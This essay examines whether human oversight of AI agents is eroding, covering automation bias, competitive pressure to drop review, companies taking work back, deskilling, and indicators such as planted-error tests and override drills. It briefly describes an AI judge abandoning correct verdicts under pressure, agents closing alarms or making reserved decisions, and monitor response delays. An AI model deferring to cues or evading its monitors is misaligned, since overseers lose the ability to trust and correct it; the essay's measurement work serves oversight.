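AI reviewers can also be too deferential. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether other agents had completed their tasks. When researchers added a remark that contradicted its first verdict, it abandoned 36% to 48% of its correct verdicts, depending on the set of tasks. The remark also led it to correct 44% to 81% of its wrong verdicts, so part of the apparent improvement in judgement came from following the cue. If an AI reviewer and the human who reviews after it are both deferential, an organisation has less protection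 than it would expect from two reviews.

### Telling skilled supervision from rubber-stamping

A skilled supervisor approves less of an agent's work when that work gets worse. If the share of harmful requests rose from 2% to 4%, the approval rate of a reviewer who caught them all would fall by about two percentage points, while the rate of someone who clicked "approve" automatically would stay the same. Companies can test this by planting errors at realistic times, including late in the day and during a backlog. They would also need to count the good proposals that reviewers reject, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Some of the planted errors should be subtle, because a reviewer who catches a command that deletes a database may still miss a misleading summary.

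Researchers can't plant errors in decisions that have no right answer, but they could repeat the coin-flip design. Suppose a benefits agency gives its officers the same set of test files, with the AI's recommendation chosen at random. If officers grant 80% of the claims when the AI recommends granting them and 30% when it recommends refusal, the recommendation changes the grant rate by 50 percentage points. Giving weight to advice is often sensible, but these recommendations contain no information about the claimants, so the officers would be following the AI for no good reason.

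A further comparison could show why officers follow the AI. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask people for their own view first, or make the best case for each option. If officers who write down their decision before seeing the AI's are much harder to sway, the agency can restore much of their influence by having all officers decide first. If they still follow the AI, they may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to judge the case at all, which is much harder to fix.

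An office's staff could catch every planted error, such as a forged payslip, but still grant or refuse whatever the AI suggested in cases where the rules allow leniency, even when its recommendations were random.

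## Can people take delegated work back, and does competition punish them for it?

In 2026, companies took work back from AI, a regulator restricted AI, and voters rejected AI data centres, mostly with consequences they could bear. Human review slows companies down, and dropping this review saves them more time as AI gets faster. But nobody has yet shown that organisations with strict oversight lose to those without it.

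Whether people can take delegated work back, and whether competition punishes them for it, matters more to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than how much work AI does. If people can't take the work back, a bad decision to delegate becomes permanent. Wanting to stay in charge also won't be enough if organisations that are careful about delegating lose to competitors that aren't.

### Why faster AI makes review more expensive

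Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, describes how much faster a process gets when only part of it speeds up. Suppose a task takes 100 hours, including 20 hours of human review. If AI does the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, that work takes 8 hours and the whole task takes 28, making it about 3.6 times faster. If AI also did the review ten times faster, the task would take 10 hours. With no review, it would take 8.

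| Speed of the other work | Time with human review | Time with no review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before AI | 100 hours | 80 hours | 1.25 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 28 hours | 8 hours | 3.5 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 20.8 hours | 0.8 hours | 26 times faster |

The reviewers work at the same speed in every row, but the company gains far more by dropping them in the last row. Pistillo and colleagues use this law to explain why AI companies will want to hand their remaining human steps to AI. They expect the pressure to be greatest where companies believe an early lead could become permanent.

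The law applies to a single task whose steps follow one another. A company with many separate tasks can hire more reviewers and check several tasks at once, which raises its wage bill instead of reducing its output. It can also limit how much work comes in. The blog post *the final bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted people. A volunteer project can do this more easily than a company with impatient customers.

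Dropping review also lets faults through, and somebody has to pay for them. Suppose that in the second row each finished task earns €1,000, and 2% of tasks contain a serious fault that only a reviewer would catch. A company that skips review finishes 3.5 tasks in the time a rival that reviews its work finishes one. If it can sell all of them, it earns more than the rival as long as each fault costs it less than about €36,000. That is probably true for simple websites. It is probably false for software that sets drug doses if the company has to compensate injured patients, but if they had no way to claim compensation, the company could still earn more by skipping review. Whether competition punishes oversight therefore depends partly on liability law, which people can change.

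*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a related economic problem. A firm that automates keeps all the wages it saves, but the workers it dismisses spend less, which hurts every firm. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for firms as a group, and the problem is worst in industries with many small competitors. The model shows that firms can fully understand that a race harms them and still take part in it. It covers a single period and concerns jobs, so it doesn't show that firms will stop reviewing delegated work.

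### Is human attention really the bottleneck?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that human review couldn't keep up.

In a retrospective test, the company found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, which is a good argument for adding an AI reviewer. But the test didn't cover bugs that human reviewers had caught and the AI might have missed, so it is a poor argument for removing the human reviewers.

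Anthropic's agents spend 80% of their session time waiting for people. Without those waits, the same sessions could finish in a fifth of the time. But Hochstein notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business in their report on employment at the company. Leaving an agent idle overnight may do the business almost no harm, unless a rival's agent is working.

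Hochstein also highlights the report's estimates of how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week. Marketing staff would need 12 hours, finance staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Marketing staff could still choose to read everything, but engineers and researchers have to rely on samples, summaries or other AI systems.

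There are signs of the same problem elsewhere. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on 22 million automated software workflows from August, collected by CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing code. Activity on unfinished pieces of work had risen 40% since the first quarter, but most teams weren't delivering any faster because they could start more work than they could check and combine.

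### Do organisations with less review do better?

People seem to review code less thoroughly as its volume grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. Changes with signs of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

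Less review has not clearly led to many more bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared how often programmers at a company under a "2x" mandate had to fix AI-written changes and other changes. Fixes within a week were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-written changes. But new features were also more common after them, by almost as much, so the programmers were probably just busier. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were less likely than people's to introduce a bug, but the difference was negligible.

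Both results are reassuring about AI-written code, but they only compare it with human-written code. They don't compare strict review with lax review, so they don't show what happens when a company stops reviewing AI-written code.

The closest evidence about whole organisations comes from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026) summarises DORA's 2025 report as finding that adopting AI increased both the amount of software teams delivered and the instability of their releases. According to a follow-up from May, described in *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), organisations that lack strong reviews and clear workflows "amplify chaos" when they adopt AI. If that is right, good controls help a company profit from AI, at least for now. But well-run companies tend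 to be good at many things, so their reviews may not be why they do well.

Some companies look for ways to keep control without reading every code change. Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merged each month, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases. This makes sense for a music app, where engineers can restore the previous version, but a benefits office that corrects a mistake can't give back the flat a tenant lost in the meantime.

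AI reviewers aren't yet a straightforward replacement for human ones either. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. The AI suggestions may have been worse, or more of them may have been trivial.

None of this research follows rival companies with different levels of oversight to see which one loses customers, so the competition prediction remains untested. The best evidence for it is what AI companies say about themselves. When Anthropic published its figures on automation and oversight, it wrote that it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of AI development. In *When AI builds itself*, it also says that it would expect to slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did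 the same, and that a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own haste. Still, it is a leading developer that says competition affects how it works, and we have no good reason to think it is the only one affected.

### Companies that took work back

Ford appears to have gained by reversing its growing reliance on automated quality systems, which had produced disappointing results. Over three years it hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers to look for weak points before parts reached the factory, according to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026). The chief executive put the savings on warranty and recalls at "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars.

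*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) dates the engineers' return to June 2026, the month Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. The three-year account is more plausible, because engineers who arrived in June couldn't have improved cars that people had already bought.

Ford's experience is the opposite of what the competition prediction suggests, but car makers pay for many of their own faults, so in the calculation above each fault would be very expensive for Ford.

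Other companies have found that customers wanted a person. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts after it launched an AI phone service and calls to its human staff rose instead of falling. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did as much work as 700 full-time staff. A little over a year later, its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and Klarna began hiring people again.

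Klarna's new customer-service workers have terms closer to those of ride-hailing drivers. Huxiu also mentions an employee who lost a job to AI and returned six weeks later for 40% less pay. In cases like these, people get the work back but with less bargaining power than workers had before. A full reversal would have to restore some of that power as well as the jobs.

Surveys suggest that companies often partly reverse AI-related job cuts. In February 2026 Careerminds, a company that helps people change jobs, surveyed 600 human-resources staff who had been involved in layoffs. Huxiu reports that 54.6% said AI-related cuts hadn't been worthwhile because AI needed more human oversight than they had expected. Among companies that had made such cuts, 35.6% had refilled more than half of the lost jobs, and another 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and a half. In a separate survey by the recruitment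 firm Robert Half, only 32% of companies that had removed jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar ones.

A much-quoted survey by SHL, which sells staff assessment tests, is harder to believe. SmarterArticles reports that 19.1% of the survey's American respondents said their employer had asked them back after AI replaced them. That would be around 30 million people if it were true of all employed Americans, but the Census Bureau found that AI had led to job cuts in only 2% of firms. The headline of *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) refers to nearly 20% of "workers replaced by AI", which sounds like a share of a much smaller group. The survey is more useful for showing what workers would want before returning. About half of those asked back wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees about their job, and 8% wouldn't return at all.

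Companies also cut back on agents without giving the work to people. Salesforce went from hundreds of internal agents to a few that it expected to be useful, according to *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026), but the executive in charge says every department still uses agents. The figure in VentureBeat's survey that fell from 75% to 56% in one month measured what respondents allowed or planned, so the fall doesn't show that anyone took work back.

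These cases show that companies can take work back from AI, some within months. But the decision was easy because the AI did the job badly and keeping it lost the company money. Gradual disempowerment concerns AI that does a job well by the company's standards but serves people less well by their own. A company has no profit motive to take that work back, and as AI improves, fewer companies will reverse course for the reasons Ford and Klarna did.

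### Saying no to something profitable

Cases where people gave up something they or others wanted are better evidence of real authority. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. People at OpenAI evidently could stop a release that would have made money, even while competing with Anthropic and Google.

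The delay was short, though, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Nobody outside OpenAI had used the delayed model, so no customers depended on it and OpenAI had no delegated work to take back. The case is evidence against the idea that competition makes all restraint impossible, but little evidence about whether a company could withdraw a model that thousands of businesses already rely on.

California went further on 11 November, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own finding that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The state overruled Waymo despite its good safety figures and strong reasons to continue,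 and the company then stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The order may have been unwise, since keeping safer cars off the road could lead to more deaths. It is one of the clearest tests so far of the authority to take delegated work back, but the stakes were modest. Waymo's cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and anyone who needed the freeway could drive or find a human driver. The same order would be much harder to give in a state where few people had learned to drive and freight companies no longer employed drivers.

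Voters also got their way against a wealthy industry. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. Voting is the kind of explicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken, but here it worked well. However, voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, water and pollution. They decided where companies may build, not whether any office or ministry had to give up an AI system it was already using, and a company that loses in one town can try another.

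Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal involved systems that were already running, and courts and parliaments eventually stopped the harm. These cases and the Waymo order suggest governments can still reverse decisions about automation when they want to. In each case, people who could do the work without AI were still available.

### Outages and rusty skills

An outage shows how people cope when they lose AI without warning. In spring 2023, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks after a ruling by the country's data-protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered.

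The ban looks like a temporary inconvenience, but there are two reasons not to assume that losing access to AI would be one now. First, use of tools for getting around the ban also rose, so some of the programmers may have recovered by regaining access. Second, they had been using a chatbot for only a few months. An engineer quoted in *When AI builds itself* hadn't written any code for about five months, and another employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". We don't know how such a team would cope with four weeks without AI.

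People may also get worse at a task while AI is helping them with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

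The drop in detection is large enough to matter to patients, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. The centres performed many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so the doctors may have been rushed. The study also covered only about three months before and after the change. Doctors who had done thousands of examinations may have become less attentive, which a few weeks of practice might correct. The researchers didn't test whether detection recovered.

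Organisations can do something about this kind of decline. Mitchell and colleagues call for working practices that counteract it, and airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Practice takes time, however, and a company under pressure to drop its reviews will also be under pressure to drop practice sessions.

### Where will the next reviewers come from?

A doctor who is out of practice can recover much sooner than a profession that has stopped training people. At Anthropic, junior staff made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Hochstein worries that if the whole industry hires this way, it will eventually run out of senior engineers.

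Anthropic may employ more juniors than before, even though their share of technical staff fell. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, notes that the company tripled in size in a year and that the number of technical jobs was still rising. If the technical staff only doubled while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors would have grown by a third. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted in the Guardian also questioned Anthropic's motives, because its report came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company that sells agents benefits when investors believe that agents can replace staff. But about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in April that they had reduced hiring because of AI, which is more direct evidence than the fall in the junior share.

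So far, the effect in the wider economy is small or absent. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) found no effect on unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. It did find a 14% relative decline in the hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into these occupations, but the decline was barely statistically significant and could have other causes. Some employers are hiring more graduates. Illingworth reports that IBM is tripling its intake, even though an AI agent now answers 94% of queries to its human-resources department.

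Ford could bring back veterans because they had been hired as beginners decades earlier. If companies stop hiring beginners, employment figures would be slow to show the resulting shortage of reviewers. Suppose it takes ten years to learn to check an agent's work on a bank's payment system, and banks stop hiring beginners in 2027. People hired earlier would keep qualifying until 2036, so the supply of new reviewers would look healthy for nearly a decade. If the banks noticed the shortage in 2040 and started hiring beginners again that year, the first of them would be ready in 2050. Until then, the banks would depend on an ageing group of experts and on whatever their AI systems reported.

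## Which measurements would tell us most?

The most useful measurements would test whether people can still catch an AI agent's mistakes, overrule it and do the work without it. Most published figures instead measure how much work agents do, which is easier because companies already record it.

To help choose between the rival accounts, an indicator should have sharply different values depending on whether gradual disempowerment, correctable delegation, power concentration or slow adoption is under way. It should also be measurable, and an organisation shouldn't be able to improve the number without improving the thing it stands for. In the invoice example, the agent could handle the same share of invoices in a company whose clerk understands the payments as in one whose clerk clicks "approve" all day. But if fake invoices were planted, the two clerks would probably catch very different numbers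 of them.

### Proposals so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggested measures for each of the systems they worry about. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, what fraction of major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, AI's role in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. For culture, they suggest comparing how much popular content people and AI create, and tracking how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become.

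AI's share of GDP would probably rise under correctable delegation as well as under gradual disempowerment, so it is closer to a measure of adoption than of disempowerment. It would also be hard to calculate, because when a law firm uses AI agents to draft a contract, the client pays the firm, and a statistician would have to decide how much of the fee to attribute to the AI. The share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages would be simpler to calculate and is more directly relevant to the argument about rentier states.

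To test directly whether people can understand the law, researchers could give members of parliament a bill they had just passed and ask them to explain, without using AI, what it would do in ten specific cases. Kulveit and colleagues instead use the complexity of legislation as a proxy, but most people found tax codes incomprehensible long before AI, and a longer law could be easier to follow if an AI explained it well.

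Measuring the effect of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring influence itself. Researchers would need cases in which voters wanted something that powerful institutions had reason to resist, such as the local votes on data centres, and would have to record who got their way. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they often lack an outside reference point for judging how well such systems serve people. They also leave open how large a loss of influence would be critical.

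Pistillo and colleagues propose measures for AI companies that avoid simple counts of work, because these are no longer informative. AI's share of new code can hardly rise further once it is above 90%. The volume of output is also uninformative. When OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, around 10,000 agents generated 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 88 hours. A person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that much. The ratio of AI output to human output would be enormous whether people or AIs had chosen the project and judged the result.

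Their measures therefore concern review and decisions. The main measure of review is the share of deliberately planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They would also time each stage of the response to a real problem: from the agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to the first human look, and from that look to the repair. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the agent. Measuring only the time to the first look would have given 18 minutes and left out the time it took to stop the agent.

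Many alarms at once could make the delay far longer. People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and at that rate 5,000 alarms would take them almost two years. The company would no doubt speed up in an emergency, but outsiders don't know by how much.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model, and to disclose every case in which an agent made one anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering such a rule but hasn't said which decisions it would cover. A list alone would prove little, because an executive could approve whatever the agents propose. Pistillo and colleagues would also plant flawed proposals and count how many the executives reject.

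It would also help to know how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments without approval, and whether AI leads every task in any line of research. An average can hide such a case. If AI leads 26% of a company's research, that work could be spread thinly across every project or include a few projects that no person is really running.

### Planting errors on purpose

Planting errors has two US precedents outside AI. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fake weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must test samples whose results only the assessors know, alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

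Planting errors in AI agents' work lets a tester measure how many the reviewers miss, because the tester knows how many there are. Counting the real threats that reviewers find shows little about how many they miss because, as in airport screening, real threats are rare and a reviewer who misses one may never find out.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how well people do in practice, because reviewers, like AI models, behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. A reader commenting on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* adds that testers will tend to plant errors they already expect and can easily describe. The reader also points out that an organisation can identify a failure correctly and still respond slowly, or not at all, for fear of liability. A good test would therefore continue until someone had fixed the planted error,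 with a safeguard to stop it from taking effect in the meantime.

Measurements should also cover the whole chain of checks together. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. But the company's figures imply that its classifier would have missed about 116 of those commands, and people caught only six of the 116, or about 5%. A company that tested its software and its staff separately could therefore overestimate how well each catches what the other misses.

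Planting more errors also makes the estimated catch rate more precise. If a hospital plants ten errors and its staff catch eight, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If it plants 100 and they catch 80, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Small offices might have to run the test for a year, or pool their results with similar offices, to learn much.

### Scoring indicators by how far they would move a forecast

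McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) developed a systematic way to choose indicators. Their team at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The team turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events, with checkable criteria. Small groups of superforecasters and experts then estimated how likely some of these events were, and how likely extinction would be if each happened.

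A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average:

score = [P(event) × shift if it happens + P(no event) × shift if it doesn't] ÷ starting uncertainty

The "shift" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The starting uncertainty is the entropy of the original estimate. An answer that removed all the uncertainty would score 100%. An event scores low if it would change nobody's mind, or if it would be shocking but almost certainly won't happen.

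One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. They gave a particular warning sign a 0.5% chance of appearing by 2030, and said that it would raise the risk to 10%. The sign scored 25% despite being unlikely, because half of the forecaster's total risk came from scenarios in which the sign appeared (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). If it didn't appear by 2030, their estimate would fall by about half.

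That sign was "administrative disempowerment", the one in the study closest to gradual disempowerment. It would count as having happened if, for example, AI systems prevented at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Among the questions about 2030, it had the highest average score with both superforecasters (3.6%) and experts worried about AI (1.3%). Without one superforecaster, for whom it scored 25%, the superforecasters' average would have been about 0.5%.

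Another question was whether AI would autonomously buy more than $1 million of goods or services a year, which resembles Kulveit and colleagues' measure of unsupervised spending. The question ranked last for the superforecasters, at 0.02%. On average, they gave such spending a 35% chance of happening but didn't think it would change the risk. The question ranked second for the experts, at 0.98%, although only four of them answered it.

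These rankings are weak evidence, and the study's method is more useful than its results. At most eight superforecasters and six experts answered any question, and the differences between questions weren't statistically significant. The study was also about extinction, and people could lose their influence without dying, so an indicator that is useless for predicting one might still help predict the other.

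A companion study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found that sceptics and worried participants differed a fair amount on which questions would be informative. Sceptics tended to want real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, while the worried group's top questions were mostly about alignment. People who disagree about gradual disempowerment may also need different evidence. Adoption figures should matter a lot to someone who expects slow adoption, but they would barely affect the views of someone like Davidson, who already expects AI to do nearly all the work but thinks AI's owners will stay in charge.

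Later work has opened the method to more people. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invited the public to forecast extinction and four of the most informative indicators, then estimate how each indicator would change the extinction forecast. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people take the structure of someone else's forecast and fill in their own probabilities. Nobody appears to have used the method to score indicators of gradual disempowerment.

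This scoring method does work with the invented numbers from the earlier illustration, in which the probability of disempowerment started at 10%. Learning whether AI use is rising fast would score about 1.7%. Learning whether AI is gaining authority while reviewers stop catching its errors would score about 15%, almost nine times as much.

### Ten indicators, ranked

The table lists the most informative indicators first. This order is a judgement, not the result of a study. It depends on how clearly an indicator would distinguish between the four accounts, whether anyone could measure it, and how hard it would be to game. Evidence about whether a loss of influence would be permanent gets extra weight.

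| | Indicator | Gradual disempowerment | Correctable delegation | Power concentration | Slow adoption | Data so far | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time and cost to resume human operation | Very high, or nobody can | Low, and staff practise | High, unless the owner prepares | Low | Outages and a few companies that rehired | A planned drill is easier than a real failure |
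| 2 | Successful overrides that cost something | Rare or ineffective | Staff, courts and voters succeed | Only the owner succeeds | Possible, but seldom needed | Isolated cases | Few overrides may mean good agents |
| 3 | Who sets the goals | Agents suggest, people agree | Many people | The owner | People | Coding sessions and companies' own statements | People may choose from a list an agent wrote |
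| 4 | Seeded errors caught | Few | Most | Few, if the owner doesn't care | Varies | A large test on coding, but none published on AI companies' safety reviewers | Planted errors may be too easy |
| 5 | Unreviewed consequential actions | Many, with loose limits | Some, within firm limits | Many | Few | No direct count | Organisations decide what is "consequential" |
| 6 | Time to review and repair | Growing | Short | Short if the owner's interests are at stake | Short | Single incidents | Agents may close alarms themselves |
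| 7 | Unsupervised AI spending | High | Moderate to high | High | Low | None for companies | Large totals may be routine orders |
| 8 | Unsupervised run time | Long | Long | Long | Short | Logs from coding agents | A long run may be slow or harmless |
| 9 | AI-written share of output | High | High | High | Lower | AI companies and public code | Includes work nobody needed |
| 10 | Adoption rate | High | High | High | Low | Official surveys | Any use counts as "yes" |

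The most useful measurement is the time and cost of resuming human operation, because a loss of influence isn't permanent if people have a realistic way to restore it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low value doesn't show whether people could regain it. An organisation could test this by switching an agent off for a week and recording how much work the staff complete, how many mistakes they make and what it costs. Sharma and colleagues rated individual users' reliance in a similar way. At the bottom of their scale, the person uses AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it, while higher up, the person struggles when it is unavailable.

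The results of a drill need to be compared with an earlier baseline. Suppose a benefits clerk can settle 70 of 100 cases correctly without AI in 2026 and 80 with it. By 2028 she still settles 80 with AI, but only 40 without. Comparing only the two 2028 figures would make the AI look four times as helpful as before, because it now adds 40 correct cases instead of 10. But the gap has grown only because the clerk has got worse at working without it.

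*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the comparison at the start. Its formal index of disempowerment is:

what the person could originally attain alone − what they can expect to attain while responding to the AI's advice

The index measures both against the person's original goals, so the clerk's AI still adds only 10 cases in 2028. The fall from 70 to 40 is a separate measure of what the office would lose in an outage. Nobody could calculate the full index for a real person, because that would require a value for everything the person wants. But before an office gives its staff an agent, it can record what they are able to do.

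Researchers can't tell gradual disempowerment from power concentration by running a drill in which staff work without AI agents, because either could leave nobody able to do the work. They can tell the two apart by recording whose orders succeed when people try to override the agents. They should count only overrides that lose the organisation money or delay its work, because giving way on trivial matters shows very little about who is in charge.

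Statements about who sets the goals are weaker evidence. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, but a company whose managers always chose the first item on an agent's list could honestly say the same. Randomising the agent's recommendations, as in the trial with the fictional farms, would show how often the managers follow them.

The last four indicators are most useful when they are low, because they then limit how far gradual disempowerment can have gone.

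### When does unsupervised work matter?

The importance of unsupervised delegation depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose two offices each use an agent that makes 10,000 unreviewed decisions a month, 100 of them wrong. In one office, the agent reorders stationery. A stock check finds 90 of the wrong orders, and staff return the goods. In the other, the agent suspends housing benefit. Appeals and audits find 20 of the wrong suspensions, leaving 80 households without money the state owes them.

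Both offices would report the same amount of unsupervised delegation. If the benefits office has also dismissed all the staff who could reconsider a case, even the 20 households that proved a mistake depend on the agent to correct it.

The same cut in human review can be harmless or serious, depending on whether somebody can still correct the decisions that weren't checked. Suppose the benefits office used to check every decision and now checks a random 5% afterwards. Careful reviewers who spot nine in ten mistakes would find four or five of the 100 wrong suspensions. That may be enough to reveal that the agent keeps misreading the same form, and the office can then find and reverse the other cases. But if the households have already lost their homes, the office has discovered the pattern too late to help most of them.

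More unsupervised delegation or less review should barely raise an estimate of the risk while agents' actions are minor and easy to reverse. It should raise the estimate much more if agents are taking on higher-stakes decisions, staff are catching fewer of the errors planted to test them, and nobody could take the work back over from the agents.

### Why combinations are more informative

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but few innocent situations would produce all three together. A careful company may let agents act alone within firm limits. Its staff may be poor at spotting the agents' errors, but the agents may seldom make any. A chip factory couldn't go back to working by hand, but its managers still control the machines.

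The next table illustrates this with invented probabilities. It uses the same starting estimates as before: 10% for gradual disempowerment, 60% for correctable delegation, and 15% each for power concentration and slow adoption.

| Sign | Gradual disempowerment | Correctable delegation | Power concentration | Slow adoption | New estimate of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many consequential actions without review | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 18% |
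| Staff miss most planted errors | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Nobody could resume the work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 28% |
| All three | 0.448 | 0.016 | 0.175 | 0.003 | 55% |

The last row multiplies the probabilities above it, which is correct only if the signs are independent under each account, and they may not be. An office with too few staff will miss more errors and also struggle to resume the work. In that case the two signs partly measure the same shortage, and 55% is too high. The signs also have to come from the same organisations. If banks have no fallback and software companies have weak reviewers, nobody has observed both signs together.

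Even with all three signs, power concentration would have a probability of 32%, and one more test could make it the most likely account. Suppose the owner orders the agents to do something unprofitable, and they obey. If obedience has a probability of 0.4 under gradual disempowerment and 0.9 under the other accounts, the probability of disempowerment falls to 35% and that of power concentration rises to 47%.

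McCaslin and colleagues also asked superforecasters to consider every combination of four warning signs, and seven replied. If cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction appeared, and AI caused over a million unintended deaths that met with an ineffective response, their average estimate of the risk of extinction would rise by a factor of 6.6. If the other two signs, administrative disempowerment and a power-seeking AI system, appeared as well, it would rise by a factor of 10.7 in total. The extra signs added information, but less than they would have if they didn't overlap with the first two.

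### Gaming, access and thresholds

Organisations will try to improve any number that has consequences for them. If a regulator counts unreviewed payments above €5,000, a company can split a €20,000 purchase into five payments of €4,000. If the regulator measures how quickly people deal with alarms, the company can let agents close most of them, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want separate figures for alarms that no person reviewed. A company that plants errors to test its own reviewers can choose obvious ones. An outside body should design the errors and change them regularly, and the reviewers' managers shouldn't know when they will appear.

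Companies' own reports can also mislead without containing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

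A reader of the public version could reasonably have concluded that the company was still some way from its safety threshold, a factor of two, but METR, which had access to the private version, was much less sure of this.

Independent access helps only if outsiders can also say whether information was withheld from publication. For its study of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had removed information and whether any findings depended heavily on it. Readers at least learned that most of the best evidence was missing. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power goes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through. The result might have been hard to interpret anyway. IT之家 reports that Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computing power than training a leading model,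 so safety's share of computing power doesn't show its share of the company's effort.

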